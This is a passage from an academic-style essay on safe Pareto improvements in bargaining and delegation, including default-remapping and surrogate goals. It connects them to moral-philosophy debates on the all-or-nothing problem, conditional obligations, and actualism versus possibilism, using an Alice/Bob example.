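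Softening affects these shares too. If a hearing worth −5 to each replaces the ordinary lawsuit, the difference between *d*₁ and *d*₂ is still zero and the land is still split equally. But if the same hearing replaces the nastier lawsuit, Alice's share falls from 56 to 50. She would keep her 56 only if the softened outcome were 12 better for her than for Bob, as with −5 and −17. So improving both players' disagreement payoffs can make one of them worse off if they use those payoffs to divide the land.

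How far this applies outside the model depends on whether people can bind themselves to threats. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, modelled bargaining as alternating offers, with and without commitment to threats, and matched the standard models' results only by adding assumptions. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, give Nash's solution a firmer foundation and extend the reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where they find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem than in Nash's one-off setting. Players who deal with each other repeatedly may therefore have more reason to invest in a bad default.

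### Proving what the default was

Some of these problems would disappear if the players could prove what they would have done. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study this case, which they call *default-remapping*. Each player credibly reveals her default action, and the players commit to a function Ψ that assigns a replacement to each default outcome.

Other people can check afterwards whether the players carried out the replacement, so a court or the players' reputations could enforce it. They can't infer the default from how the players acted, so the players need separate evidence of it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this a strong assumption but say it might hold if, for example, a player is known to copy the strategy of some public figure or to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper.

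If all players can reveal their defaults, an SPI exists exactly when at least one outcome that remains after removing dominated actions is inefficient. Ordinary Chicken, which no token game could improve without side payments, now has an SPI. The drivers agree that if both would have dared, both will swerve, which replaces a crash worth −5 to each with an outcome worth 1 to each. They leave every other outcome unchanged. This SPI doesn't rely on the assumption about isomorphic games, because the drivers play no substitute game.

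The same example shows why the evidence has to be good. If the drivers could announce their own defaults, each would say that she would have dared, since this gives her 2 instead of 1 if the other would have swerved, and 1 instead of 0 if the other would have dared. Both would then get 1, including a driver who would have won 2 without the agreement. A token game avoids this by keeping the original game's payoff structure, so the players have no new reason to dare. Default-remapping can drop that structure only if nobody can adjust her default with Ψ in mind.

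When every player can make such commitments, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether an SPI exists, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size. The algorithm only has to check whether any remaining outcome has room for improvement. It can also find the best SPI under a linear objective, such as the players' total expected utility, or get arbitrarily close if no best one exists.

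The problem is much harder if only one player can reveal and remap her default, because the other player then chooses his own response. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, the first player chooses between *T*₁ and *T*₂ by default. She commits to play *R*₁ if she would have played *T*₁, and *R*₂ if she would have played *T*₂. This makes two new actions, *F*₁ and *F*₂, attractive to the second player, who plays them instead of *C*₁ and *C*₂.

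| Default outcome | Payoffs | Replacement | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁, *C*₁ | 4, 2 | *R*₁, *F*₁ | 5, 3 |
| *T*₁, *C*₂ | 1, 1 | *R*₁, *F*₂ | 3, 2 |
| *T*₂, *C*₁ | 1, 1 | *R*₂, *F*₁ | 2, 2 |
| *T*₂, *C*₂ | 2, 4 | *R*₂, *F*₂ | 3, 5 |

The second player gets exactly 1 more in each row, so he faces the same strategic problem as before and should make the corresponding choice. The first player's gains can vary, because her default already fixes what she does. Finding this kind of SPI requires finding a part of the larger game that matches the original from the second player's point of view. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether such an SPI exists is NP-hard, even with two players. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For a small game like this one, a computer can try every possibility.

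### Should the default count at all?

The best case for giving weight to the default starts from consent. If Bob refuses a proposal, he gets whatever follows from refusing, so he won't agree to anything he expects to be worse for him. An SPI can pass this test even if Alice and Bob disagree about what is fair and how likely a clash is. Oesterheld and colleagues add the practical point that buying off a potential threatener requires estimating what the threatener would otherwise do in order to set the price, whereas a surrogate goal needs no such estimate.

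But the consent argument supports only the default that would actually follow a refusal, and people can manipulate that default. It includes the aggressive lawyer Alice hired because she expected softening, and the nastier lawsuit she prepared to improve her share. The more weight an agreement gives this default, the more a player can gain by making it worse for the other side. The default of ignorance is harder to manipulate this way, but Bob can't fall back on it, because refusing to sign won't bring back the usual lawyer once Alice has hired the aggressive one.

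Consent also gives Alice no reason to adopt a default-relative rule. What Bob would do after a refusal affects which contracts he will sign, but Alice already takes this into account if she maximizes expected utility. The default matters beyond that only if people have some claim to the position they held before anyone thought of softening. Such a claim is plausible for Bob's half of the land, but much less so for an extortionist's bargaining position, which a perfect surrogate goal would preserve as fully as his victim's.

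## Is there a duty to improve on what one would otherwise do?

Even if an extortionist's bargaining position deserves no protection, one can still tell him that if he is going to threaten somebody, he should threaten the platinum sphere. This advice is only to improve on what he already intends to do. The theorem about SPIs might support a similar requirement for Alice: if she would otherwise delegate plainly, she should soften instead. This is weaker than the claim that softening is her best option, so it might avoid the justification gap. Moral philosophers have studied such requirements, mostly in cases of rescue and charity, where the requirements can run into problems when there is a third option.

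### One child or two

Joe Horton presented the central case in his 2017 paper *The All or Nothing Problem*. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child and lose both your arms, or save both children and lose both your arms. McMahan (2018) discusses this case in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, alongside a similar one that Derek Parfit described in 1982.

It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing your arms is a great sacrifice, but it seems wrong to save only one child, because you could save the other as well with no further sacrifice. Horton adds the principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to do the first rather than the second. Together, these claims imply that you ought to save nobody rather than only one child, which is hard to believe.

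Doing nothing is permitted, and saving one child is better than doing nothing, but saving only one is wrong because you could save both. If you couldn't save both, saving one would be permissible and even heroic. So an option can improve on a permitted default and still be forbidden because of something else the agent could do.

The case differs from Alice's in that saving one child is not a Pareto improvement on saving nobody. The rescuer would lose her arms, and that loss is her excuse for doing nothing. Alice loses nothing by softening, so she has no such excuse for plain delegation.

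A closer parallel is exploitation. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism* (2021), one of the responses to Horton listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of: The All or Nothing Problem*, Daniel Muñoz asks how paying sweatshop wages could be wrong if the workers benefit. An employer may have no duty to hire anyone, and a badly paid job may leave both sides better off than no job. Offering that job may still be wrong if the employer could easily have paid more. Horton thinks exploitation and the all or nothing problem need different answers, while Muñoz offers one answer to both. An SPI could attract the same complaint. The flat bonus, for instance, gave Alice all the gains, although she and Bob could have shared them.

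### If you will not save both

Horton's own solution depends on what the rescuer is willing to do. Someone unwilling to lose her arms for either child may do nothing. But someone willing to lose them for one child can't cite that loss as a reason to leave the other, so she ought to save both. If she is not going to save both, she ought to do the next best thing and save one.

In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Theron Pummer raises two difficulties for Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice to help others was willing to make it, so the view implies that nobody who makes one goes beyond her duty. It also implies that two people can behave in the same way and only one of them act wrongly. Suppose both keep their arms and let the children die, but one was torn and would have been willing to help. On Horton's view, only she acted wrongly.

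McMahan also doubts that willingness can create the duty. He imagines a burning building with a child near one entrance and a caged bird near the other, and no time to use both entrances. A bird lover is willing to risk her life for the bird. McMahan does not think her passion for birds obliges her to take the same risk for a child. In his view, the duty arises once she has taken the risk. If she has entered a room that contains both the child and the bird and can carry only one, she must take the child, because doing so no longer requires a sacrifice.

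His explanation also covers rescues that happen in steps. If you can save one child first and then the other without further sacrifice, saving the first is permissible, but stopping there would be wrong. The same reasoning applies to Alice if softening leaves her free to commit to Dare afterwards. Softening is then a step towards the softened commitment, not an alternative to it.

McMahan finds it harder to judge cases in which the agent can act only once. In one such case, a racist can save a white person at great personal sacrifice, and could also save a black person with no further sacrifice, but refuses to save the black person. McMahan cannot believe that the racist is morally required to let both die. He suggests that saving only the white person is wrong but not impermissible, though he is not confident that this is coherent.

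Pummer avoids the need for such a category by using *conditional obligations*, which tell an agent what to do given that she will or won't do something else. *Whether and Where to Give* (Pummer 2016) describes a person who can stop one of two runaway trains by sacrificing an arm. One train would kill one stranger and the other would kill a hundred. She has no unconditional duty to stop either train, but if she stops one, she ought to stop the one that would kill a hundred.

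What should she do, then, if she won't save the hundred? In the 2019 paper, Pummer answers by rejecting Horton's connecting principle. Suppose you can press a button that saves a hundred children, or another that saves the same hundred and also prevents a separate child from losing a foot. Pressing either button will give you an excruciating death. You are allowed to press neither, but pressing the first seems wrong, since the second does more good for the same sacrifice. Horton's principle requires somebody who won't press the second button to press neither, and so to let a hundred children die because she won't also save another child's foot.

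Pummer instead proposes a *conditional permission* to do the next best thing or nothing if you are not going to do the best thing. If three children are at risk and saving any number of them requires the same sacrifice, you ought to save all three or none. If you won't save all three, you ought to save two or none, so saving only one is still not acceptable.

### Avoiding the default and choosing the improvement

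Suppose again that *q*, the probability that Bob's side gives way to a commitment, is 0.9, so that committing to Dare is better for Alice than softening. Consider two instructions:

- Do not delegate plainly when you could soften.
- Soften.

Alice can follow the first instruction by softening or by committing, but the second only by softening. So the first implies the second only if she sets the commitment aside. The next table shows what she should do after setting different options aside.

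| Option set aside | Options left | Best option left when *q* is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | Commitment to Dare |
| Commitment to Dare | Plain and softened delegation | Softened delegation |
| Softened delegation | Plain delegation and the commitment | Commitment to Dare |
| Plain delegation | Softened delegation and the commitment | Commitment to Dare |

The SPI theorem settles only the second row.

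Philosophers interpret a requirement such as "if you are not going to commit, you ought to soften" in more than one way. On the *wide-scope* interpretation, "ought" governs the whole conditional, so Alice ought to commit or soften. With these three options, this just means she ought not to delegate plainly. On the *dyadic* interpretation, she ought to take the best of the options that remain after she excludes the commitment. Muñoz and Pummer's *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation* (2021) builds on the similar idea that conditionals restrict the range of things under consideration, according to its summary on PhilArchive.

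Alice cannot reason from "I will not commit" to "I ought to soften" on either interpretation. Pummer's example is a murderer who can kill brutally or gently. If he is going to kill, he ought to kill gently, but it doesn't follow from this and the fact that he will kill that he ought to kill gently, because he ought not to kill at all. Similarly, the extortionist's victim can reasonably urge him to threaten the platinum sphere without granting that he may threaten anything.

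Having an option can also change the value of the others, even if one sets it aside. Pummer describes someone who can sacrifice both arms to save either a child's left arm or both that arm and another child's life. If she could save only the arm, doing so might be permissible. But since she could save a life as well, saving only the arm may be so disrespectful to the other child that doing nothing would be better. Alice's payoffs don't depend on her other options in this way, because she loses 1 in a softened crash whether or not she could have committed. But when a rejected option does affect the value of the others, someone who compares only the default and the improvement may rank even those two wrongly.

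Another problem with the original proposal is that it applied to Alice if she *would otherwise* delegate plainly, even though she might still be willing to commit. A commuter who would take the bus if nobody raised the question may be willing to take the train once she compares routes. Similarly, Alice's default is evidence of what she will do if she doesn't reconsider, but she can still make the commitment.

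### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes, though, what an agent would do later affects what she ought to do now. *Actualists* and *possibilists* disagree about how. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Jackson and Pargetter (1986) use to defend actualism in *Oughts, options, and actualism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the original version to Holly Smith.

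In that version, a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but she would not write it if she agreed.

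Actualists evaluate each act by what would in fact happen if the agent performed it, so they conclude that the professor ought to decline. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to perform an act if it belongs to the best course of action she can carry out over her life. They conclude that the professor ought to agree, since she can agree and then write the review.

If Alice can commit by making a single decision now, the two views agree that she ought to do so when *q* is 0.9. Committing would be worth 1.3 to her regardless of her inclination to delegate, so an actualist doesn't treat that inclination as a reason to choose an option worth less.

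The views conflict if committing takes more than one step. Suppose that on Monday Bob offers to soften the crash if Alice gives up making any commitments. If she declines, she can commit on Tuesday, but she would lose her nerve and delegate without committing.

| Monday | Tuesday | Value to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Decline Bob's offer | Commit to Dare | 1.3 |
| Accept Bob's offer | Delegate with softening | 0.6 |
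| Decline Bob's offer | Delegate plainly | −0.2 |

A possibilist says Alice ought to decline, because that is the first step of the best plan open to her. An actualist says she ought to accept, because she would get 0.6 by accepting and −0.2 by declining. If Alice gives herself a probability *p* of committing on Tuesday, declining is worth 1.3*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.2. She should then accept if *p* is below about 0.53.

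This is the best case for the conditional requirement, because Alice would otherwise take the default, and under actualism she should take the improvement instead. But the argument relies on a prediction that she would lose her nerve on Tuesday, which the SPI theorem does not establish. If she would go through with the commitment, an actualist would tell her to decline Bob's offer. She also has to compare everything else she could do on Monday, and if she could commit immediately, she should do that.

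Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism makes an agent's obligations relative to a set of options. Alice ought to accept when the options are the two things she can do on Monday, but she ought to decline and then commit when the options are the three complete plans. She can't do both, but Jackson and Pargetter deny that this makes it impossible for her to do everything she ought. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply. If Alice did decline and commit, it would be false that she would delegate plainly after declining, so she would have had no obligation to accept.

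*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage that distinguishes evaluating options from selecting the right set of options. The SPI theorem helps evaluate the options, but it doesn't show that the set should contain only the default and its improvement.

Critics of Jackson and Pargetter have shown how much the choice of option set matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, in order from best to worst. If he did not gamble, he would kill someone. So if his options are "gamble" and "don't gamble", he ought to gamble, even though he could go to work. Philosophers call this the *lumping problem*, because "don't gamble" lumps going to work together with murder. Asking Alice whether to adopt an SPI can have the same effect. "Don't soften" covers both the commitment and plain delegation,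 and if she would otherwise delegate plainly, softening looks like the obvious choice.

### Does Alice's weakness excuse her?

Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape obligations by having a bad character. Under actualism, the professor is free to decline only because she would not keep her word. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he is able to kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. Actualists answer that possibilism can require an act that would lead to disaster. Under possibilism, the professor ought to agree to write the review, however much the student would suffer when she failed to write it.

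Possibilists can answer this with conditional duties. The professor ought to agree and write the review, but given that she would not write it, she ought to decline. If she declines, she avoids the worst result but still fails in her unconditional duty. The possibilist Fred Feldman adds that good advice need not state a person's actual duty. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and lives depend on his turning right, one should tell him to turn left. So a friend who knows that Alice will lose her nerve can advise her to accept Bob's offer even if possibilism is correct.

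The objection therefore has little force against a conditional duty. Telling Alice to soften if she won't commit adds a demand without cancelling any other. The objection does apply to someone who drops the condition, such as an extortionist who says he ought to threaten the sphere because he would otherwise have threatened a life. He is using his own bad intention as an excuse.

The case for excusing Alice is stronger, because the 0.7 she gives up by softening is her own loss. The philosopher Christopher Woodard gives a similar example of a nervous flyer who could buy a plane ticket but would not board the plane. He finds it hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket, though the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that intuitions about such cases are mixed. If Alice loses her nerve and softens, Bob is also better off, since he gets 0.6 instead of the −0.5 he would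 expect from her commitment.

It would be different if she refused an option that was fairer to Bob. In the land dispute, Alice might say that softening is the best option left because she won't accept an equal split, but she could still choose to accept it. Pummer considers a similar move by donors who stop giving to an inefficient charity and give nothing, merely to avoid doing wrong. He suggests that keeping the money might be permissible only for an appropriate reason, such as the cost of giving it away. Similarly, Alice would need a reason for rejecting the equal split other than "otherwise I would have to do it".

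### The requirement that the theorem supports

If an expected utility maximizer gives a crash some chance, the SPI theorem rules out the default for her. It also supports a requirement to choose the improvement if she will take one of those two options. The requirement doesn't apply merely because she would have taken the default if nobody had proposed the improvement.

Even ruling out the default depends on the decision theory. In *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, Spencer (2019) rejects the principle that an option is never permissible if another is better in every state the agent considers possible, where a state specifies how results depend causally on her choice. He accepts the weaker principle that an option is required if it is better in every such state than *every* alternative.

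In Spencer's counterexample, either a white box or a black box contains \$100. The agent points to a box with either hand and gets what is in it, plus \$5 if she uses her right hand. Yesterday a predictor tried to put the money in the box she would not choose. His predictions of which box she chooses are 90% reliable if she uses her right hand but only 50% reliable if she uses her left. Wherever the money is, pointing to a given box with the right hand earns \$5 more than pointing to the same box with the left. But she should expect only 0.1 × 100 + 5 = \$15 if she uses her right hand, and \$50 if she uses her left. Spencer thinks she may use her left hand. If she can point only to the white box, however, his second principle requires her to use her right.

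Bob might resemble this predictor if he had guessed in advance whether Alice would accept an improvement, and had chosen a more aggressive representative if he expected her to. Accepting would be better for her whichever representative he had chosen, but it would also be evidence that she faced the aggressive one. Many causal decision theorists would disregard that evidence and still rule out the default. Spencer's second principle would not settle the matter if Alice had a third option that the improvement did not beat in every state. The principle also wouldn't apply directly to softened delegation, which beats plain delegation only in a crash. It could apply to the flat bonus, which gives Alice 2 more in every case, but only if the bonus also beat all her other options.
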